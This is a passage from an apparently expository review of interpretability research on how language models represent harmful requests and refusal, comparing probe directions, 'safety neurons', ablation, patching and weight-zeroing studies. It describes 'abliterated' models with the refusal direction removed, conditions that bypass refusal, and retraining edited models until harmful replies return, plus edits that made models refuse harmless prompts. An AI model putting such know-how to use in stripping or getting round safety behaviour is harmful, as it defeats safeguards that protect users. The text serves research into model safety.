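The cosine similarity between the two columns is 0.998, an angle of about 4 degrees. A new prompt with activations of 2, 1 and 3 scores 3.44 with one direction and 3.50 with the other. But the top neuron is A in sample 1 and C in sample 2. With η = 0.6, SIREN's rule would select A and B from sample 1 and B and C from sample 2, a Jaccard overlap of 0.33.

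The same thing happens with thousands of coordinates. Let D be the distance between the true averages, V the total variance of the activations within a class, and n the number of examples per class. Two independent samples then give directions with a cosine similarity of roughly

D² / (D² + 2V/n)

If V is five times D², the similarity is 0.91 (25 degrees) with 100 examples per class and 0.99 (8 degrees) with 1,000. In the earlier calculation for normally distributed weights, a correlation of 0.99 between two runs gave lists with an overlap of only 0.69, so almost a fifth of each list would be new even though the direction would be nearly the same.

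Directions also avoid the rotation problem that affects SIREN's residual-stream coordinates. If someone rotates the residual stream, the mean-difference direction rotates with it, so every prompt keeps its score.

Weight vectors from L1 probes don't have this stability. If one run puts all its weight on neuron 812 and another puts it all on a near-duplicate, neuron 2077, the two weight vectors are perpendicular even though the probes' scores are almost identical. Comparing two probes' scores on the same prompts, as well as their directions, is therefore safer.

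### How well does one direction transfer?

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) fitted directions in 12 small models with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. The models came from four families, each with a base model, an instruction-tuned version and an "abliterated" version with the refusal direction removed. The paper fitted the directions on 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 100 harmless ones from Alpaca.

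The mean AUROC was 0.982. The paper's list of contributions attributes this to the mean-difference direction, but its results show that the score came from a direction that started as the mean difference and was then optimized further. The plain mean difference scored 0.975.

The gap between the two directions looks larger at a strict cutoff. When at most 1% of harmless prompts are flagged, the optimized direction detects 79.7% of harmful prompts and the mean difference detects 70.6%.

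The optimized direction also worked on datasets that played no part in the fitting. XSTest consists of harmless prompts that look harmful.

| Harmful prompts | AUROC against Alpaca | AUROC against XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

These are good results for 200 training prompts, but confounds may account for some of the accuracy. Every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop and almost no Alpaca prompt did, so this difference alone gave an AUROC above 0.99 until Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation. Oddly, the direction separated harmful prompts more easily from XSTest, which should be the harder comparison. XSTest consists largely of questions and AdvBench of commands, so phrasing may have helped. Even a random direction had an average AUROC of 0.64, which suggests some broad difference between the prompts,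 such as length, also contributes.

Llorente-Saguer then applied each base model's mean-difference direction to the instruction-tuned version of the same model. In three model families, instruction tuning had rotated the direction by 17 to 39 degrees, and the base model's direction scored within 0.01 of a newly fitted one. In Gemma 3, it had rotated the direction by 73 degrees. The base model's direction still had an AUROC of 0.922, but at the 1% cutoff it caught only 17.5% of harmful prompts, compared with 75.1% for a newly fitted direction.

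Removing refusal made little difference with the optimized direction. In the per-model results, abliterated models scored within 0.007 of their instruction-tuned counterparts. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal.

In Llorente-Saguer's study, the AUROC of the mean difference stopped improving at about 50 examples per class. The study doesn't report the angle between directions from different samples, so the direction's stability is still a prediction from the formula above.

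### Is there only one harmfulness direction?

How researchers read the activations affects the direction much more than adding 50 prompts does. In most experiments, Llorente-Saguer took each coordinate's highest value across the prompt, but in others used the activation at the last token after the chat formatting. On the four instruction-tuned models, directions from these two methods were about 73 degrees apart in the same layer. They are clearly different directions, though more alike than random ones, which would be close to 90 degrees apart.

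Each direction also detected harm well without the other. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction from the activations and fitted a new direction to the highest values, the AUROC changed by at most 0.02. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction specific to how the activations are read, not a unique feature that the model uses. Taking the highest value of each coordinate also makes the result depend on the choice of axes, so this version is no longer protected against rotation.

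Within a single reading method, the signal looked more concentrated. After Llorente-Saguer removed the mean-difference direction, a newly optimized direction had an average AUROC of only 0.60 with the highest values and 0.78 with the last token. But much of this drop follows from the removal itself, which makes the two classes' averages identical in the training data. With equal class sizes and identical averages, no linear probe can achieve a lower cross-entropy loss on those data than one that gives every prompt the same score, however the model represents harm. Llorente-Saguer's objective is slightly different, which allows a small recovery.

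Removing a different vector gave the opposite result. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for each of 55 types of harm, such as racial hate, employment scams and weapons. They removed each probe's weight vector from the activations and trained a new probe, which was again highly accurate. A probe's weight vector usually differs from the mean difference, so removing it leaves much of that difference in place.

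### Do different harms share a direction?

The 55 weight vectors pointed in almost the same direction. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their total squared length. If the vectors were equally long, each would typically lie within about 13 degrees of that direction. Shah and colleagues conclude that harmfulness occupies a nearly one-dimensional space.

The probes may also share a direction because of the comparison set. Each probe saw 10 prompts about its type of harm and 10 harmless ones from Alpaca. If the harmful prompts all differ from Alpaca in the same way, for example in phrasing, the probes will share a direction whether or not it represents harm. The highest-scoring words suggest this. For weapons in layer 16 and data theft in layer 19, nine of the top ten words were the same, including "Talal", "Halifax", "Fairfield" and "the".

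The probes also transferred poorly. Their mean accuracy was 0.90 on held-out data of the same kind but 0.65 on a mix of HarmBench prompts and grade-school math problems. For probes on the residual stream, it fell from 0.89 to 0.60. With only ten prompts per type, better data might improve transfer. Still, 55 probes can agree closely even when what they share is mostly wrong. Maruyama and Pace, who used 1,000 prompts per type, found that the directions for different harms stayed distinct.

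### What a direction gives up

A direction has a weight on every coordinate, so it can't serve as a list of safety neurons. NeST requires such a list to select the neurons it retrains. A direction supports the claim that harm is detectable in a layer, but not the claim that particular neurons in the layer carry it.

The direction w also combines everything that separates the two sets of prompts into a single score. If harm, refusal and question marks all differ between the sets, w contains some of each. With a list of neurons or SAE features, a researcher can at least inspect each item separately, which is how Smith and colleagues noticed the question marks.

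A researcher can work back from a direction to neurons. A feed-forward neuron's direct contribution to the harm score at a given token is

activation × (column of W₂ · w)

A researcher can rank neurons by the average difference in this contribution between harmful and harmless prompts. This ranking has a clearer meaning than a list of probe weights because it measures what each neuron writes along w. But the researcher must again choose a cutoff, and neurons near it can move on or off the list even when w hardly changes.

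## What do interventions on the chosen neurons show?

To test the causal claim, researchers have to change the selected neurons and see whether the model behaves differently. Jiao and colleagues did not run this test for SIREN, and in the hallucination audit, changing the selected neurons had about as much effect as changing random ones. NeST retrains only the selected neurons, which shows that retraining them can change behavior, but not that they controlled it before retraining. Other safety studies have found much stronger effects, but none of them chose its units with a sparse probe.

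### Ablation and patching

The simplest intervention is ablation, which sets a neuron's activation to zero or to its average over many texts. Activation patching uses the neuron's value from another run, for example on a different prompt or in a different version of the model. Suppose neuron 812 has an activation of 5 on a harmful prompt and 1 on a harmless version of it. Ablation could set it to 0 on the harmful prompt, while patching would set it to 1, a value the model actually produces. If the model refuses before the change and answers after it, the neuron contributes to refusal.

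A set of neurons is necessary for a behavior if disabling the set removes the behavior. It is sufficient if activating the set produces the behavior in a model that otherwise lacks it. If refusal requires signals from both neuron 812 and neuron 2077, each neuron is necessary but not sufficient. If either signal is enough, the model still refuses when only one neuron is disabled, so each is sufficient but not necessary.

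A large enough change to any part of a model can disrupt it, so these experiments need a comparison with random units. Because some layers affect the output more than others, the usual comparison is a layer-matched random control, which has the same number of units in each layer as the selected set. If changing the selected set has a much larger effect than changing the control, the choice of units within layers matters, although other sets might have an equally large effect.

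A neuron can detect harm without affecting behavior if later layers don't use its output or if another neuron supplies the same signal. It may also respond to an outcome that earlier layers have already determined. For example, a neuron in the last layer that fires whenever the model is about to refuse would predict refusal almost perfectly, but switching it off might have no effect.

### Neurons that change during safety training

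Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, selected neurons by comparing two versions of the same model. One had only learned to follow instructions, and the other had also learned to prefer harmless replies to harmful ones. The first version replied to 200 prompts. Chen and colleagues then ran both versions on the same text and calculated a score for each feed-forward neuron:

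change score = √(average of (activation with safety training − activation without it)²)

The average covers every token in the replies. The 20,000 highest-scoring neurons in each model were selected, which is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2 7B, 4.4% in Mistral 7B and 2.9% in Gemma 7B.

To test these neurons, they copied their activations from the safety-trained version into the other version at every token of a new reply. A separate model scored how harmful the replies were, with lower scores for safer replies. These are the results on the BeaverTails dataset:

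| Model | Without safety training | With neurons patched | With safety training | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −2.4 | −12.0 | −11.8 | 102% |
| Mistral 7B | −7.6 | −13.3 | −13.5 | 97% |
| Gemma 7B | −8.2 | −12.6 | −13.6 | 81% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that patching about 5% of neurons restores over 90% of safety performance. That figure is correct as a ratio of the patched score to the safety-trained score, but Gemma's ratio was already 60% before any patching. A better measure is how much of the gap between the unpatched and safety-trained scores patching closes, which ranges from 67% to 104% on three other datasets. Patching random neurons from the same layers had no effect.

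The experiment supports a claim of sufficiency. Zhao and colleagues had earlier found that switching off about 0.5% of the neurons in Llama-2-7B-Chat removed most of its safety, which is better evidence of necessity, though for a different set of neurons.

The selection was also very consistent. When Chen and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95%. If that is the share of each list that reappears in another, the Jaccard overlap is at least 0.90. However, their training method makes consistency easier, because it leaves the original weights fixed and learns only a multiplier for each neuron's activation. A neuron's change score therefore depends partly on how large its activations usually are, which varies little between seeds. They acknowledge that the effect of ordinary training, which changes all the weights, is unknown.

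Many of these neurons are not specific to safety. When Chen and colleagues trained the models to be helpful instead of harmless and repeated the selection, about 15,000 of the 20,000 neurons were on both lists, a Jaccard overlap of 0.6, compared with at most 0.03 by chance. Copying the shared neurons' activations from the helpful version of Llama 2 into the harmless one made its replies more helpful but less safe, and copying in the other direction did the reverse. The same neurons seem to serve both goals with different activations. Training on reasoning gave a much less similar ranking, so the method doesn't just find neurons that change during any training.

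### Random neurons detect harm almost as well

Chen and colleagues also used their chosen neurons as a detector. They trained a logistic regression on Llama 2's activations at the last token of a prompt to predict whether the reply would be harmful. The table gives the detector's average accuracy on four datasets it was not trained on.

| Number of neurons | Selected neurons | Layer-matched random neurons |
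|---|---|---|
| 150 | 77.8% | 75.0% |
| 1,500 | 79.4% | 78.8% |

With 1,500 neurons, the random sets did slightly better on three of the four datasets. Yet patching random neurons, even 20,000 at a time, had no effect on safety. In this model, information about harm is spread across many neurons, but fewer of them can change behavior.

Chen and colleagues looked at which tokens each of the top neurons makes more likely, and found no clear connection to safety there either. Some neurons promoted words related to food, some conjunctions and some closing brackets. Someone searching for neurons with harm-related meanings might have missed these neurons.

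### Reproducible rankings can be wrong

In *Faithfulness to Refusal*, Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of choosing which rows of the attention and feed-forward weight matrices to switch off. Zeroing a row sets one of the matrix's outputs to zero. In models that multiply two expansions entry by entry, zeroing a feed-forward neuron's row in either expansion makes the product zero, which silences the neuron. Zeroing rows elsewhere has other effects, such as removing one coordinate of what a block adds to the residual stream.

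Some methods rank rows by the size of their weights or outputs. Mean activation uses the average absolute output, and Wanda combines the weights with the size of the inputs. Attribution methods instead estimate how much each row contributes to a particular result. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides credit for the model's output among units, working backward layer by layer. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the output's sensitivity to each unit as the input changes from zero to its actual value.

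In the first test, Eswar and colleagues zeroed the 30% of rows that each method ranked as least important for ordinary text. They then measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. The unedited Llama-3.1-8B model has a perplexity of 10.6. To measure stability, they compared rankings based on 8 text samples with rankings based on 128. The 128 samples included the original 8, and this overlap inflates the stability figures somewhat.

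| Ranking method | Rank correlation (Spearman) | Jaccard overlap at 30% | Perplexity after zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean activation | 0.994 | 0.93 | 139,874 |
| Wanda | 0.9998 | 0.98 | 360,083 |
| IG | 0.965 | 0.76 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 0.64 | 830 |
| IG and LRP combined | 0.945 | 0.73 | 66 |

Removing the rows ranked as unimportant by the two most reproducible methods broke the model. A ranking can be reproducible because it measures something that barely depends on the text. Ranking rows by average weight uses no text, so it gives the same list every time. Removing the rows ranked as unimportant this way led to a perplexity of about 1.05 million, worse than the 762,000 from removing random rows.

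### Making a model refuse by zeroing rows

Eswar and colleagues then tested whether zeroing rows could make models refuse more harmful requests. They scored how strongly a model favored openings such as "Unfortunately" over openings such as "Sure", and used LRP or IG to find the rows that pushed it towards complying. The score for each row is

score = rank on harmful prompts − rank on harmless prompts − λ × rank on ordinary text

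where each rank is a percentile within the layer. The first two terms rank rows by how much they promote compliance, and the last protects rows that the model needs for ordinary text. Zeroing the highest-scoring rows should therefore make the model refuse harmful requests without damaging its other abilities.

They tried 36 combinations of λ and the share of rows set to zero. Among the combinations where the model refused at most 10% of similar harmless prompts and had a perplexity of at most 100, they reported the one with the most refusals of harmful prompts. Choosing the best of 36 results makes the reported rates somewhat optimistic.

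On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, LRP raised the refusal rate for hate prompts from 49% to 82%, and IG raised it to 84%. For crime prompts, the rate reached 91% with LRP and 84% with IG. Yet across the four models and five types of harm, the two methods' top 1% of rows had a Jaccard overlap of only 3% to 6%, still well above the 0.5% expected by chance. About 6% to 11% of the rows on one list were also on the other.

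Neither method was consistently better. IG won in nine of ten comparisons on two smaller Llama models, but the two methods won equally often on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B combined.

Mean activation was meant to increase refusals of hate prompts but lowered them from 49% to 12%. It was a weak baseline, however, because it appears to rank rows by the size of their outputs without comparing harmful and harmless prompts. The study didn't include a probe, so its results don't show whether a probe's weights would identify rows that change refusal.

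### Were the random controls fair?

For each type of harm, Eswar and colleagues compared the LRP rows in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with three random sets matched to them by layer. The last column is for a separate random selection, which they did not match by layer but for which they ran a separate search for the best share of rows.

| Type of harm | Share of rows zeroed by LRP | Refusals with LRP | Layer-matched random | Random with its own search |
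|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 0.814 | 0.274 | 0.384 |
| Crime | 2% | 0.926 | 0.264 | 0.298 |
| Adult | 1% | 0.498 | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| Medical | 10% | 0.768 | 0.003 | 0.120 |
| Legal | 10% | 0.560 | 0.005 | 0.066 |

The LRP rows beat the layer-matched controls by 0.46 to 0.77. This comparison favors LRP, because the controls used the share of rows that worked best for LRP. Against random rows with a separate search for their best share, the lead is smaller but still large, at 0.43 to 0.65.

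Unlike LRP, the controls also did not spare rows that matter for ordinary text. In a smaller Llama model, zeroing a random 10% of rows raised perplexity from 13 to about 7,000. The medical and legal controls therefore probably produced incoherent text, which does not count as refusal. For hate, editing the layer-matched rows lowered the refusal rate below the unedited model's 0.49, so part of LRP's 0.54 lead comes from damage done by the control. A fairer control would use random rows that matter equally little for ordinary text. Even so, LRP's lead on hate and crime is large enough that the choice of rows within layers probably matters.

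The edits had substantial side effects. On harmless prompts that look harmful, attribution-based edits raised the refusal rate from about 30% to between 57% and 88%. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems, was 51% before the edits. It fell by 22 to 34 percentage points after the hate and crime edits, and to zero after the medical and legal edits with LRP. The edits seem to have made the models more likely to refuse anything that sounds dangerous, rather than more accurate at recognizing harm.

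The selected rows also depended on the type of harm. With LRP on Qwen3-8B, the lists for hate and crime had a Jaccard overlap of 0.445, and those for medical and legal harm had an overlap of 0.287. Pairs with one type from each group overlapped by at most 0.13. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B. The model may handle the two groups differently, or the prompts within each group may have more words in common.

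### How different were the two sets?

Eswar and colleagues conclude that refusal lies in a "redundant subspace", in which many different sets of rows work. The low overlap between the rows that LRP and IG select is limited evidence for this.

The first is that different rows can belong to the same neuron. If LRP zeroes a neuron's row in one expansion and IG zeroes its row in the other, both silence that neuron, but the lists don't overlap there. This can't easily explain all of the difference. If both methods chose the same neurons and randomly picked one of each neuron's two rows, the expected overlap would be about 0.33.

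The shared rows might also account for most of the effect. For hate prompts in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the top 1% lists contain about 13,800 rows each and share roughly 1,500. Eswar and colleagues could test this by zeroing only the shared rows, and then only the unshared rows from each list. If zeroing the unshared rows worked just as well with either list, the case that different sets can be equally effective would be much stronger.

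### A compact set of weights for harmful replies

The possibility that a few shared rows matter most is more plausible in light of a study that removed individual weights. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model write harmful replies. For each weight, they estimated

change in loss if the weight is zeroed ≈ −weight × slope of the loss

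The loss measures how poorly the model predicts a reply, and the slope is how quickly the loss changes with the weight. They selected the weights whose removal would most increase the loss on harmful replies, then excluded those also important for ordinary instructions.

Zeroing about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights greatly reduced harmful replies, even under conditions that normally bypass refusal. In an 8-billion-parameter model, that is 40,000 to 80,000 weights, about as many as 10 to 20 rows of a feed-forward expansion matrix in Llama-3.1-8B contain. By comparison, Eswar and colleagues' LRP edit for hate zeroed about 27,500 rows, or more than 110 million weights.

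The harmfulness score still fell by 82% to 95% in three models whose ability to refuse had been disabled, so the effect was not just an increase in refusals. Their scores on a trivia test fell by at most five percentage points, but they often replied to harmful requests with incoherent text. The removal was less effective in one test of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where the harmfulness score fell only from 0.43 to 0.24.

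Orgad and colleagues compared these weights with random ones that matched them in number and size within each weight matrix. Zeroing the random weights had almost no effect. Zeroing the same number of next-ranked weights, with the top set left intact, reduced harmful replies, but by less than zeroing the top set. The selected weights therefore matter more than others, but no sharp boundary separates them from the rest.

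They also affect some harmless behavior. After the change, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The two Qwen models usually still answered, but often apologized first.

### Producing harm and recognizing it

Models that had lost much of their ability to write harmful replies could still recognize harmful requests and explain the dangers. Orgad and colleagues also looked for the sets of weights behind producing, refusing, explaining and detecting harmful content. The Jaccard overlap between any two sets was below 0.033. Units selected for detecting harmful content may therefore overlap little with those selected for producing it.

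Detection was also hard to isolate in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where removing enough weights to impair it damaged factual recall and made the model's text less coherent. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, removing weights could impair detection with little effect on the other abilities. Detection here means answering a yes-or-no question about whether a request is harmful, so the test covers more than the internal signal that a probe reads. Still, the Llama result is a reason to doubt that every model has a small, separate set of units for recognizing harm.

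Removing weights selected using one type of harm also reduced harmful replies of other types. For example, removing weights identified from requests for malware reduced hate speech. This is compatible with the separate groups that Eswar and colleagues found, because groups can differ in most of their members and still share a few influential ones.

However, the shared weights do not seem to control all bad behavior. The conference version of *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content Using a Distinct, Unified Mechanism* linked them to emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful material makes it misbehave more generally. In the revised version, removing the weights for harmful replies did not reduce emergent misalignment, and Orgad and colleagues conclude that the two problems are distinct.

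### Can a compact set also be one of many?

Both studies remove parts of a model that support harmful replies. Eswar and colleagues describe the removal as sufficient to install refusal, while Orgad and colleagues describe the removed weights as necessary for harmful replies. Both descriptions can be true of the same edit.

Removing either the LRP rows or the IG rows made the model refuse, so "redundant" can also be misleading here. If the two sets were backups for each other, the model would have kept answering after losing one. Compliance therefore depended on both, either because each set was necessary in itself or because their combined contribution was only just enough.

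Suppose 120 rows each add one point in favor of complying, and the model complies if the total is at least 101. Removing any 20 rows makes it refuse, so two researchers could get the same result with no rows in common. If some rows were worth 10 points each and the total were still 120, removing two of those would also be enough. So a small set of influential units can exist alongside many other sets whose removal has the same effect. The size of the small set shows how few changes can disrupt the behavior, but not how many parts produce it. Orgad and colleagues similarly note that the model collapses if they keep only the selected weights and zero the rest.

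Overlap can also be hard to interpret when sets differ in size. Orgad and colleagues report an overlap of 0.02% between two sets of weights involved in refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one about 2,600 times as large as the other. Even if the larger set contained all of the smaller one, the Jaccard overlap would be only 0.04%. If the reported 0.02% is a Jaccard overlap, the larger set contained about half of the smaller one.

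### When other units compensate

If the model has real backup neurons, ablation could instead make important neurons look unimportant. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal reaches 1, and neurons 812 and 2077 each add 1.2. Switching off either neuron leaves the signal at 1.2, so the model still refuses. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that neither mattered.

A backup neuron in a later layer could also stay inactive until the signal it replaces is missing. The small effects in the hallucination audit are therefore weak evidence that the selected neurons do nothing. Switching off groups of neurons with similar activations would be a better test, since there are quickly too many pairs to test each one.

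Further training gives a model more opportunity to compensate for an edit. When Orgad and colleagues trained their edited models on a few harmful examples, the models largely regained the ability to write harmful replies, although some replies had the right structure but no useful content. Other weights may have taken over the function of the zeroed ones, or the training may have made the zeroed weights nonzero again, but either way much of the underlying knowledge had survived the edit.

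### Does ablation put the model in an unfamiliar state?

A common objection to ablation is that zeroing many units gives later layers inputs unlike any in training. This mismatch may make the model fail even if the removed units had no special role in the behavior.

Eswar and colleagues reply that they compare equally large edits. In the test on ordinary text, they subtract the perplexity after zeroing the least important rows from the perplexity after zeroing the most important ones, and argue that this cancels out any general shock. But zeroing rows with large outputs changes a model's internal state more than zeroing rows with small ones, so the shock need not be equal. For the combined ranking, the two perplexities are 1.54 million and 66, so the subtraction also makes little difference.

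Their random controls are a better answer, because zeroing rows at random did not produce the same pattern. They also point out that the edited models kept their other abilities, which a generally broken model would not. This is fairly convincing for hate and crime, where perplexity rose by only two to four points and the models refused at most 8% of the matched harmless prompts. The loss in arithmetic still shows some general damage. The argument fails for the medical and legal edits, which left the model unable to solve any of the arithmetic problems.

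Researchers can also retrain a model after each removal so that it adapts to the missing units. But retraining lets other units take over the work of the removed ones, so it tests whether the model can learn to do without those units, not whether it was using them.

Patching avoids part of the problem because every copied activation comes from a real run. The combination of activations can still be one that no real run produces, but patching did little general damage in Chen and colleagues' experiments, where patching 20,000 neurons in the versions without safety training raised perplexity by at most 0.1.
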